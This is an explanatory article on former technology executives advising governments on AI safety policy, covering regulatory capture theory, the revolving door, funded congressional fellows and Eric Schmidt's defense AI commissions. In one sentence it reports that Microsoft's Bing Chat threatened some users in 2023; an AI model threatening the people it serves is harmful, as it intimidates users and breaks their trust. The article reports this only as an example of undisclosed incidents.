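# Former technology executives as advisers on AI safety policy

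## Who are these advisers, and what is regulatory capture?

Governments that want to oversee advanced AI have to learn about it from others, quite often from people who used to run or finance technology companies. Former executives and investors now hold government posts, sit on commissions, advise presidents and prime ministers part-time, write books that officials read, and meet foreign counterparts to discuss AI. In all these ways they influence AI safety policy, which here means the rules and institutions for testing, restricting and overseeing advanced AI, along with the export controls and state laws that some of them have worked on.

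Former technology executives are attractive as advisers because they know how the companies work, and career officials often don't. The worry about them is older than AI. Economists and political scientists call it regulatory capture, meaning policy that serves the regulated industry at the public's expense because of that industry's influence. The term is much narrower than its loose use suggests, since people sometimes apply it to any official with a past in business.

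### Five roles

The advisers differ most in how much they can decide. A full-time official can decide a lot. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was once second-in-command at the ride-hailing company Uber. The Verge's *Pete Hegseth's Pentagon AI bro squad includes a former Uber executive* reports that he has led negotiations with the AI company Anthropic. Someone in that position can commit a department to a contract or a policy, within the law and the secretary's wishes.

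Part-time advisers usually make recommendations for someone else to sign. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence over the US executive branch. He served as a special government employee, a temporary official whom US law limits to 130 days' work in a year and who may keep an outside job. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, has played a similar role in Britain. Outside jobs cause problems because US law normally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but a conflict-of-interest waiver gives them written permission to do so. Even without formal power, an adviser who drafts an order for a president to sign may shape policy more than most people with the authority to issue rules.

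Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission was an advisory committee, a group of outsiders that gives a government formal recommendations. Such recommendations take effect only if Congress or an agency acts on them.

Authors have no formal power and don't have to fill in a disclosure form before they publish. Craig Mundie, formerly Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer, wrote the book *Genesis* (2024) with Schmidt and Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state.

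Diplomacy can be official or unofficial. Jacob Helberg once advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir and, as US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, can now negotiate on his government's behalf. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) includes an entry on him. Mundie has joined track-two talks with Chinese counterparts. Track-two talks are unofficial discussions between private citizens of different countries, often held with their governments' knowledge. Participants can try out ideas that officials would hesitate to raise, but they can't make binding agreements.

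### How former is "former"?

Elon Musk was still a serving executive while he advised the White House, a role he held until the end of May 2025. Iwayemi (2026), in the same series of profiles, lists him as chief executive of both Tesla and the AI company xAI. Serving executives owe duties to a company while they advise, so their loyalties are clearly divided. A former executive who sold every share years ago and has no plan to go back is at the opposite extreme. Most former executives fall somewhere in between. For example, an investor can resign from a board days before starting to advise a minister and still own part of a fund whose value depends on what the minister does.

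Former laboratory researchers are a separate group. Geoffrey Irving, for instance, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the British government's AI safety institute. These researchers may also own shares in a laboratory, but they built or studied models and did not run the business, so they are a useful comparison with former executives.

A former executive can keep four kinds of ties to the industry after resigning. The simplest is financial holdings, such as shares, options or a stake in a venture fund. The second is the expectation of a job, a board seat or backing for a new fund after leaving government, which may make an adviser reluctant to annoy the people who would offer it. Holdings and expected jobs are both retained interests, meaning anything an adviser still stands to gain from industry. The third is friendships and loyalties, which need not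 involve money. The fourth is a professional outlook, which includes settled views on what counts as a serious risk, how fast a product should ship, and whether regulators generally help.

*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) explains how ties that involve no money could still influence policy. In what Kwak calls cultural capture, officials come to share an industry's outlook because they lean toward people they see as similar to themselves, look up to or know. Kwak draws on laboratory experiments. In one, researchers gave some participants "star" status after a trivia quiz, in effect at random, and the stars then got better offers in a bargaining game. In another, Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although they had been assigned to platoons at random.

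A bargaining game is very different from an export-control decision. Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture determined a policy, because people always have several reasons for their beliefs. He does offer an anecdote from 2010, when staff from the new US consumer finance bureau visited a large financial institution. An executive introduced himself to a visitor he took for one of the bureau's staff. The visitor answered, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for a bank regulator.

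Kwak explains how regulators pick up bankers' views by dealing with bankers. A former technology executive already holds his industry's views when he becomes an adviser, and they are hard to separate from the expertise that got him invited. An ethics office can tell him to sell his shares, but not to give up views he formed over twenty years in the industry.

### The revolving door

The revolving door is the movement of people between an industry and the government bodies that regulate it or buy from it. Michael and Sacks moved inward, from industry into government or advising, while Dean Ball moved outward, from government into industry. Ball was the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, and by August 2026 the Revolving Door Project listed him as head of strategic futures at OpenAI. Outward moves are relevant to advisers because an official who hopes to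 join a company later has a reason to treat it gently now, and because people who leave often come back when their party returns to power.

In a letter to sixteen inspectors general, Senator Elizabeth Warren and other lawmakers say the Trump administration had appointed or nominated at least 21 former lobbyists to senior posts by 2025. That figure covers lobbyists of all kinds, not just those from technology.

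The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) counts senior officials from the Biden administration who have gone on to AI companies. The count stood at 98 on August 3, 2026, and at more than 100 a week later. *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), from the same group, places 22 of them at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta. Two of OpenAI's hires came from the Commerce Department office that ran the subsidies for chip manufacturing.

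Some of the people who moved had worked directly on AI safety policy. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* names two at Anthropic, Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly. Chhabra had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council. Kelly had been a White House economic adviser and then the first director of the US AI Safety Institute. The institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

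The Revolving Door Project wants a future Democratic administration to keep the people on its list out of senior posts, especially in AI and procurement, so it is not a neutral source. It defines an AI company broadly, including venture firms that invest prominently in AI startups, as well as lobbying groups and consultancies with AI clients. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together account for 45 names, fewer than half. The group's researchers looked for people who had made the move, so nobody can work out from their list what share of senior Biden officials did so. They acknowledge that some career officials may have left only because of the Trump administration's attacks on the civil service. A hundred-odd senior people is still a lot, and the group checked their work histories against professional biographies and government records. But nobody can tell from a list of jobs whether any of them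 did an AI company a favor while in office.

### What counts as capture

The best-known account of regulatory capture is the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although it never uses that phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit." Industries want the state to subsidize them, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and help fix prices. In one of his examples, from the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

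On Stigler's account, a strict rule can be a sign of capture, because it may be there to keep newcomers out. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) uses this argument against new AI-specific laws, which he expects the largest technology companies to shape in their own favor. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) observes that most commentators on AI mean Stigler's version when they talk about capture. But companies can also lobby for weaker rules or for none, and the 17 policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mostly about absent, weak or lopsided regulation. So the two sides of an argument over an AI bill sometimes accuse each other of serving the industry's interests.

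Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviewed the theory and evidence up to that time, including work on revolving doors. Adapting his account and others, Wei and colleagues say capture occurs when industry influence on policymakers produces a policy that goes against the public interest. By this definition, a bad policy that no company pushed for is not capture, nor is a good policy that companies lobbied hard to get. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as desirable because regulators need the technical knowledge.

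*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture more strictly, as an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directing regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, then show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest. They must also show that the industry acted on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

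Suppose an adviser owns shares in a chipmaker and recommends looser export controls, and the government loosens them. The adviser has a conflict of interest, but that alone does not establish regulatory capture. The old controls may have done no good, or the president may have already decided to loosen them. Even if the adviser did influence the decision and it harmed the public, Carpenter and Moss would also look at what the chipmaker did. An adviser who acts on old convictions, without any company asking him to, might not meet their test. Kwak accepts this about cultural capture, which he treats as one route to capture but not always an instance of it. This gap is awkward when judging former executives, because many of them would be expected to act on old convictions.

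Even serious misconduct at an agency does not necessarily mean that industry has captured it. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach's review of Carpenter and Moss's book, describes Christopher Carrigan's chapter on the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling in the Gulf of Mexico before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The agency's record included bribery and excessive gifts, but Carrigan found that it put energy production first because there was a broad public consensus that it should.

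Wallach thinks the definition is exceptionally demanding because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss acknowledge the difficulty. They consider the old Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, the case closest to full proof, but they find the evidence incomplete even there. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests judging the public interest by the statutes that Congress has passed. That works where a statute sets a clear goal, but much of the dispute over frontier AI is about whether to have a statute at all. Wallach's other objection, that critics who have called an agency captured no longer feel obliged to explain why its policy is bad, is harder to dismiss. People who object to an adviser's shareholdings could likewise skip explaining what is wrong with the adviser's policy advice.

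Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new policy and agency. Capture is weak when industry influence reduces a rule's benefits but the public still gains from it, and they suspect that some weak capture occurs almost everywhere. For example, a former executive could weaken a requirement to test frontier models, leaving the public worse off than under the original draft but better off than with no requirement.

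## How does an adviser's view become policy?

Advisers without the authority to sign orders have to work through officials. They can influence which problems officials focus on, give them information they can't check, write text that they adopt, help choose or pay their staff, or make some opinions seem respectable and others foolish. Most of this happens in private, so researchers have had to rely on interviews, news reports and public company filings.

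### What policy experts say

Wei and colleagues did the main study of capture in AI policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, four of those in Europe. The team didn't contact anyone employed at the time by a company developing general-purpose models.

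Wei showed the interviewees a table of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time. The preprint by Wei and colleagues defines 15 of these mechanisms:

| Group | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Advocacy (lobbying, private meetings, events); procedural obstruction |
| Incentives | Donations and gifts; private threats; the revolving door |
| Information | Agenda-setting; information management (withholding facts or releasing them selectively); information overload |
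| Cultural capture | Group identity; relationship networks; status |
| Indirect capture | Influence through academics, the media, private regulators such as auditors, and public relations |

Agenda-setting came up as important in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10, information management in 9, and status and media capture in 7 each. Only one interviewee mentioned information overload. Interviewees disagreed about the revolving door. Some thought it wasn't yet a major issue in AI, while one expected it to reach the scale of the defense industry once companies' fortunes depended on how an agency interpreted a line of law.

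These counts show how many people picked a mechanism from a list they had just read, not how much any mechanism changed a policy. An interviewee may know that an executive had dinner with a senator, but not what the senator would have done otherwise. Wei and colleagues didn't choose their interviewees at random, and they asked about industry in general, not about former executives in government. The interviewees also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they might well disagree about which policies harm the public. Most of them did not think US policy was already captured.

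For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture and looked for them in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. The articles covered the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, according to a summary by the AI Accountability Lab, where several of the researchers work. They found 249 instances. Framing the debate was among the most common kinds, and the most frequent argument was that regulation stifles innovation. The researchers say they are not measuring how much capture occurs. Journalists can easily report an argument that a company makes in public but rarely hear about a phone call, so a count based on news stories will tend to put framing near the top.

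### Choosing the problems

Officials can't work on everything, and an adviser who arrives before anyone has drafted a bill can affect what the bill is about. Interviewees described companies holding workshops for policymakers on which harms matter, and warning that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. A former congressional staffer complained that companies like to argue over technical details, which they know far better than Congress does.

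Advisers can also try to remove a problem from the policy agenda. Helberg, the former Palantir adviser who is now an under secretary of state, called action on discrimination by AI systems "a solution in search of a problem that really doesn't exist" (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*).

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe a subtler way to set the agenda. Leading AI companies publish frameworks in which they promise extra safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain capability, and they present those tests as sound enough to rely on. When a legislature proposes binding rules, some of the same companies stress that the science of testing is young. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote during the 2024 debate over a California bill that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively,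 too early." OpenAI had made a similar point to the US government in 2023. Yew and Judge argue that the two positions together keep officials busy improving the tests while the rules stay voluntary, though they accept that the tests may still protect people.

The two positions are compatible, since a test can be good enough for a company's own precautions and too crude to write into law. But Casper and colleagues have a good answer to the companies' conclusion. They say that a lack of evidence may be a reason to delay rules about what developers can build, but it is also a reason to require developers to register large models, assess risks and report incidents, because those requirements would produce the missing evidence.

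To show that an adviser set the agenda, a researcher would want dated drafts of a strategy from before and after the adviser arrived. It would be fairly good evidence if a topic disappeared within weeks of the adviser's arrival and no election, scandal or change of minister could explain it.

### Facts that officials can't check

Companies know much more about their models than governments do. Dickinson cites Thomas Metcalf as arguing that this gap, along with rapid innovation and concentrated resources, makes AI especially prone to regulatory capture. Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) warns that powerful organizations could use safety regulations to enrich themselves unjustly, and says that few authors have described the danger in any detail.

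The interviewees mostly complained that companies disclosed too little. OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and companies said little about their training data. Casper and colleagues add the case of Microsoft, which never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat assistant threatened some users in February 2023.

A former executive can help an official check a company's claims, because he knows what records the company is likely to keep and which of its excuses are weak. But an official who needs this help usually can't check the adviser's claims either.

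In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested a related worry, that companies gain control over regulators by supplying more technical information than anyone else. They collected 2,664 comments that businesses, universities, campaign groups and others had sent to US agencies in response to 40 proposed rules and requests for information on AI, and counted the sources each comment cited. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate.

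Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, as food companies had done in an earlier study of public health consultations. They found no reliable difference. Thirty-eight organizations made 55% of the self-citations, and only ten of those organizations were businesses. They conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone let industry capture regulators through information, but say they don't know what effect the comments had.

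The result is less reassuring than it looks because a company describing the inside of its own model often has nothing public to cite, and officials can't check what it says. Tran and colleagues themselves suggest that some commenters rely more on assertion or their own authority. Advisers with a White House pass can also give their views without filing a public comment.

The best evidence for this channel would be a specific claim that officials relied on and that a company's internal records later showed to be false or badly selective. Lawsuits and whistleblowers sometimes reveal such records. Someone would still have to find out what the adviser knew at the time, because an honest mistake looks much like deliberate deception from outside.

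### Drafting the text

Someone has to draft a rule, and busy officials may welcome a ready-made version. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, who had worked in the Biden White House, was a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government. He emailed several members of a policy network a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI, and wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reports that he also asked the recipients to keep the document off the public internet. RAND explained that the document wasn't final.

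Companies also ask for particular wording. In 2021 Google urged the EU to clarify that the AI Act did not cover open-source software, and Yew and Judge point out that the final law exempts open-source AI, apart from high-risk systems and some other uses. Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to the French AI company Mistral. Two experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues mentioned his lobbying for a provision that would have spared Mistral some of the act's requirements.

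Researchers can study drafting more easily than the other channels. They can compare an adviser's memo with successive drafts and look for odd phrases, unusual thresholds or errors that are unlikely to match by coincidence. A match on the general idea is much weaker evidence. Others besides Google wanted an open-source exemption, for example, so its inclusion in the final law doesn't show that Google's request was the reason.

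Official acknowledgment of advice doesn't show that the advice influenced policy. Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies discuss comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court, and they often cite comments they reject.

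### Choosing and paying staff

A minister building an AI team may well ask a former executive to recommend people. An executive who is also a donor can pay their salaries as well. US law lets nonprofits pay fellows who work in Congress and federal agencies, and Schmidt's philanthropy has helped fund White House science staff.

The best-known dispute over how advisers influence policy concerns Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Its main donors are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for people who became the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had in effect created. Politico found that by autumn 2023 Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators who led on AI legislation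 with then majority leader Chuck Schumer each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licenses for companies developing advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows shouldn't draft laws or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared licensing would entrench those companies. She also thought talk of future catastrophes would distract Congress from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation.

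Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, answered that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work and bought no shares. He argued that rules on frontier models would cost the richest companies most and so help smaller ones. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that Horizon didn't pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or direct fellows to particular offices. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said that the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but it had also asked for ideological diversity. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said that his fellow always worked under senior aides, and Senator Todd Young's office said that his fellow had little to do with AI policy.

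Moskovitz's promise addresses his financial interest but not his influence, since a donor can badly want a policy without profiting from it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a similar point about AI safety advocates in general, calling them the "Baptists" in the theory of bootleggers and Baptists. The theory is named after preachers who campaigned for bans on Sunday liquor sales and smugglers who profited from the bans. By that reasoning, a fellow with no interest in Anthropic's profits could still help Anthropic by getting a licensing law passed. That worry goes away only if Levine's argument about costs is right, and Politico reports that many AI experts dispute it.

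Politico established who paid the fellows and where they worked, which is more than outsiders can usually learn about influence, but the article doesn't identify any clause that a fellow changed. To measure the fellows' influence, a researcher could compare offices that took fellows with similar offices that didn't. She would also need to know each senator's position before the fellow arrived, because offices that ask for an AI fellow are presumably already worried about AI.

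Results like that could still be hard to interpret. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that extra technical staff sometimes make an office less likely to back the most extreme regulation. The staff may bring the industry's outlook with them, or people who understand the technology may be better at spotting a bad idea.

### Making a view respectable

Kwak describes three sources of cultural capture: shared identity, status and acquaintance. Status came up most often in the interviews. An employee of an EU think tank described politicians who want to be close to "the cool tech CEO." Another researcher described executives who dismiss outside experts as old and out of date and claim that the people who really build AI aren't afraid of it.

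Relationships mattered mainly for professional lobbyists and a few well-connected executives. Interviewees rarely mentioned group identity, except as party loyalty or, in Europe, national loyalty. None of them thought regulators had come to identify with the AI industry in the way Kwak describes in finance. But these views date from early 2024, and people from the industry have since taken senior US government posts.

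Some positions are also hard for a respectable official to oppose. Casper and colleagues note that opposing evidence-based policy sounds awful. They compare some calls for more evidence to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns, which delayed regulation by stressing doubt. One of their examples is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article whose 17 authors wanted a high standard of evidence before governments commit to far-reaching policies. Five of the 17 had company ties that the article didn't disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and Together.ai. A note added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it didn't name the companies.

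The article should have disclosed the ties, and a policymaker who saw only university affiliations might have given it too much weight. It is much less clear that the ties affected the argument. The other twelve authors signed the same text, including Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had complained to Politico a year earlier that Open Philanthropy's influence was "all kind of hidden." He evidently cared about undisclosed interests, and he presumably signed because he agreed with the argument.

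An experiment could isolate the effect of status better than interviews can. Researchers could give officials the same memo, with a former chief executive's name on half the copies and an unknown analyst's on the rest, and compare their decisions. Press coverage is a rougher measure of whose views count as expert. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis in which 67% of the people the New York Times quoted on AI represented technology companies and 6% represented civil society.

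### Why officials ask industry anyway

If officials shut industry out, they would probably write worse rules and might not notice when companies broke existing ones. A foundation grantmaker gave Wei and colleagues the example of Facebook, which let advertisers target housing ads by race, and said that technology companies had sometimes broken rules for ten years because enforcement staff didn't understand what was happening.

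Companies also sometimes want rules that work, because badly designed regulation is bad for business. But their help tends to come mixed with advocacy. The former congressional staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave Congress useful information along with points that suited the company. Economists have modeled when such advice is still worth having.

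Regulators need the knowledge, but they don't always need to get it from someone with a retained interest. Zwetsloot, whose institute places the fellows, told Politico that he would prefer government offices to have permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists couldn't overpower them. The reporting rules that Casper and colleagues propose would require developers to document their risk assessments, security measures and serious incidents, which would give those experts information to examine. Someone would still have to judge the quality of the risk assessments, and many of the people who can do that learned how at the companies.

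## What did Eric Schmidt's commissions change?

Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011. He has since chaired two official advisory committees on defense technology, and he funds a think tank that continues the work of the second. His work is probably the best-documented case of a technology executive advising on AI, partly because a court made one of the committees open its files.

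### The two committees

The Pentagon set up the Defense Innovation Board in 2016 to get advice from Silicon Valley, and Schmidt chaired it until 2020. The board could only make recommendations, but its members could talk to anyone at the department "on all but the most secret programs," according to a ProPublica report quoted in a letter to the defense secretary (Warren, 2022).

Schmidt was still executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, when he started. He held that post until 2017 and was the company's technical adviser until 2020. The Revolving Door Project's *Eric Schmidt*, a critical profile, credits the board's recommendations with helping to launch Project Maven, a Pentagon program begun in 2017 to analyze drone footage with AI. Google was the first AI contractor on Maven and declined to renew the contract after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter. According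 to ProPublica, Google had won a $17 million subcontract for image-recognition software a year after Schmidt, as a board member, was able to see how the Pentagon used such services. Roma Laster, who had worked for the board, objected that Schmidt and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were too close to the department. All this is a fair reason for suspicion, but neither Warren nor the Revolving Door Project offers evidence that Schmidt had any part in awarding the subcontract.

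Congress created the second committee, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), in a defense policy act signed in August 2018. The secretaries of defense and commerce and the leaders of six congressional committees chose its 15 members. The commission was to advise the president and Congress on "the methods and means necessary to advance the development" of AI for national security, so Congress had asked for faster AI development before Schmidt became chair. The law also listed nine subjects for the commission to review, including ethics.

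Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was vice chair. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, lists the other members as of December 2019. Four of them worked at the time for large technology companies that sell cloud computing to the government: Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, head of Amazon Web Services; Andrew Moore, head of AI at Google Cloud; and Eric Horvitz, director of Microsoft's research labs. Two more commissioners were technology investors, and most of the rest came from research institutes, universities or earlier government jobs.

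### What became law

The commissioners approved their final report on March 1, 2021. In September the commission said on Twitter that its work "inspired hundreds of bills" and that some were already law. It closed in October. Schmidt later said that the commission had helped get one bill "modified by $200 billion." These claims are hard to assess because a senator who drew on the report might have introduced her bill anyway. Individual recommendations are easier to check.

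The clearest sign of the commission's influence in a statute is a reference to *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of AI*, a companion document in which the commissioners set out good practice for agencies. Seven weeks after they approved the final report, senators introduced the *Advancing American AI Act* (2021), and Congress passed it in December 2022 as part of the annual defense policy act. One section of the law, *Principles and Policies for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2022), requires the White House budget director to "consider" the commission's document when writing AI guidance for federal agencies. The director must also consider an earlier executive order and the views of academics, industry and civil rights experts.

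A duty to consider a document is weak, since the director can read it and then do something else. The duty also applied to guidance that Congress had already ordered in the AI in Government Act of 2020, so the commissioners contributed a text but did not start the work.

The commission's best-known recommendation was that Congress double nondefense spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Peterson (2021) noted that this went well beyond the targets in the National AI Initiative Act, which Congress had only just passed. For 2022, the Biden administration requested $1.7 billion for civilian AI research, about a nineteenth of the commission's 2026 target. So Congress already wanted to spend more, but the commission came up with the $32 billion figure.

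Senators were still using the commission's 2021 spending figure in 2024, even though ChatGPT had since come out and changed most of the debate about AI. That May, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three other senators published the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*, which encouraged the appropriations committee to draft emergency funding to close the gap between current spending and "the NSCAI-recommended level." Roll Call's *Schumer proposes $32 billion annual spending under AI road map* (2024) put the sum in its headline and traced it to Schmidt's commission. The senators' use of the figure is fairly good evidence that the commission helped set the agenda, though the roadmap was only a request to other senators and appropriated no money.

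A much smaller sum advanced further in Congress. The Senate's version of the 2022 defense bill included an extra $75 million "for implementing the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommendations," according to Warren's letter. The Revolving Door Project reports that the final act authorized the same amount. An authorization permits spending, but Congress must appropriate the money separately.

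The commission's part in creating a national AI research infrastructure is harder to judge. Its members proposed one to give researchers outside the biggest companies access to computing power. Schmidt and Work wrote that they worried "only a few big companies and powerful states" would be able to make the largest breakthroughs. The government now runs a pilot of such a program, the National AI Research Resource. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, the pilot has reached more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, with resources from 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft bill that would write the program into law and let it accept donations from companies.

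This idea must be older than the final report, because the House Science Committee (2026) traces the task force that explored it to the National AI Initiative Act, which became law two months before the report came out. But the commissioners had already been sending Congress recommendations before then. Defense Daily's *AI Commission Approves Final Report To White House, Congress* notes that several were in the previous defense policy bill, which also contained the National AI Initiative Act. A researcher would need drafts and emails from 2020 to find out whether the task force was one of those recommendations.

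The commission's influence on chip subsidies is also hard to establish. Schmidt and Work asked for "perhaps $35 billion" to revive American chip manufacturing in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, and Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022. But Congress had already authorized grants for chip factories in the defense act of January 2021, so the commissioners at most strengthened existing support for the plan.

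### Testing, safety and China

The 750-page report contains a good deal about safety. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* summarizes the report's chapter on making AI reliable enough to use. The commissioners thought the usual ways of testing military equipment couldn't show whether an AI system would work as intended, especially alongside people, and they called for "an entirely new type" of testing. They wanted the Pentagon to test systems continuously and build new test ranges. They also asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to publish and regularly update standards, performance measures and tools.

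They also wanted a full-time senior official responsible for AI ethics and safety in every national security department and every branch of the armed services. At the time, only the Defense Department had a dedicated lead. They proposed audits, reviews of the most sensitive systems, and ways for employees to raise concerns and for people harmed by a system to appeal. Some of this was useful to specialists. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges* (2023), a study of Air Force testing, quotes the commission's case for new methods.

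Most of these proposals were for AI that the government builds or buys. They would not have required companies to test powerful models before selling them to the public, which is the subject of much of today's AI safety policy. NIST now houses CAISI, which tests frontier models, but the Biden administration set that up in 2023, after a new generation of language models had alarmed people. The commissioners also supported testing largely because they wanted the government to adopt AI. They warned that if systems often fail, officials and soldiers will avoid them and "Congress will not fund them."

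EPIC, which followed the commission closely, credited it with proposing mandatory risk assessments, an independent auditor for AI systems, and a task force to recommend legal restrictions. In comments on the draft, EPIC had also asked for "express, binding limits" on the use of AI, but the commissioners proposed none for Congress to enact. They also declined to endorse a ban on autonomous weapons.

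NSCAI's *The Final Report* gave far more space to competition with China than to the risks of AI. The last eight of its 16 chapters form a part called "Winning the Technology Competition," which covers subjects such as talent, patents, chips and the protection of American technology. Three chapters are mainly about the dangers of autonomous weapons, the reliability of AI systems, and civil liberties. Chapter titles are a crude measure, since a chapter on competition can also discuss cooperation, as the ninth does. But Inside Defense also found that the commissioners approached most of their findings "through the lens of competition with China," and Schmidt and Work themselves wrote that "we must win the AI competition."

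Some of this emphasis came from the law that created the commission, in which Congress asked how to advance AI for national defense. A commission without technology executives would probably also have written a lot about China, but it might have been less sure that the government should "partner with U.S. companies."

### Schmidt's investments

CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he led the commission and was recommending that the government spend more on AI. One was a personal stake in Beacon, which uses AI to manage freight. He had disclosed the stake to the government, but the public didn't learn of its connection with his official work until later.

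His venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, had also backed companies that sold to the military. Warren's letter, drawing on the news site Protocol, names Rebellion Defense and Duality Technologies. In 2020, the Air Force picked Rebellion Defense, among other companies, for contracts worth up to $950 million to help build a battlefield data system. Duality Technologies, which works on encryption, won contracts with the Pentagon's research agency while Schmidt chaired the commission. Protocol put the AI investments of Schmidt and his business partners at more than $2 billion. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an analysis for EPIC, adds a 20% stake in the hedge fund D. E. Shaw.

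The $950 million figure was a ceiling on what the Air Force might spend, not a payment to Rebellion. The Air Force also chose Rebellion before the commissioners had finished their final report, so the report can't have won Rebellion the contract. Schmidt's conflict of interest was broader than that contract, because he led the body that told the government to buy more AI while he held stakes in many companies that would gain if it did.

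Money may not have been Schmidt's motive, since Forbes put his fortune at $39.2 billion in July 2026 and even a very good return on a freight software company would make little difference to him. He may have both invested in AI and recommended it because he thought it would be enormously important. If so, his advice was sincere but not independent, and officials still had good reason to want a list of his holdings beside his recommendations. Warren asked the Pentagon whether it had given Schmidt a conflict-of-interest waiver, and whether anyone had advised him to sell the Beacon stake or step aside from related work.

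### The lawsuit

For its first year, the commission worked almost entirely in private. Its members and staff held dozens of meetings and heard more than 100 briefings, without announcing the meetings in advance or letting the public in. EPIC asked the Pentagon for records in February 2019 and the commission that September. When neither produced them, EPIC sued the Pentagon, the commission and Schmidt on September 27, 2019.

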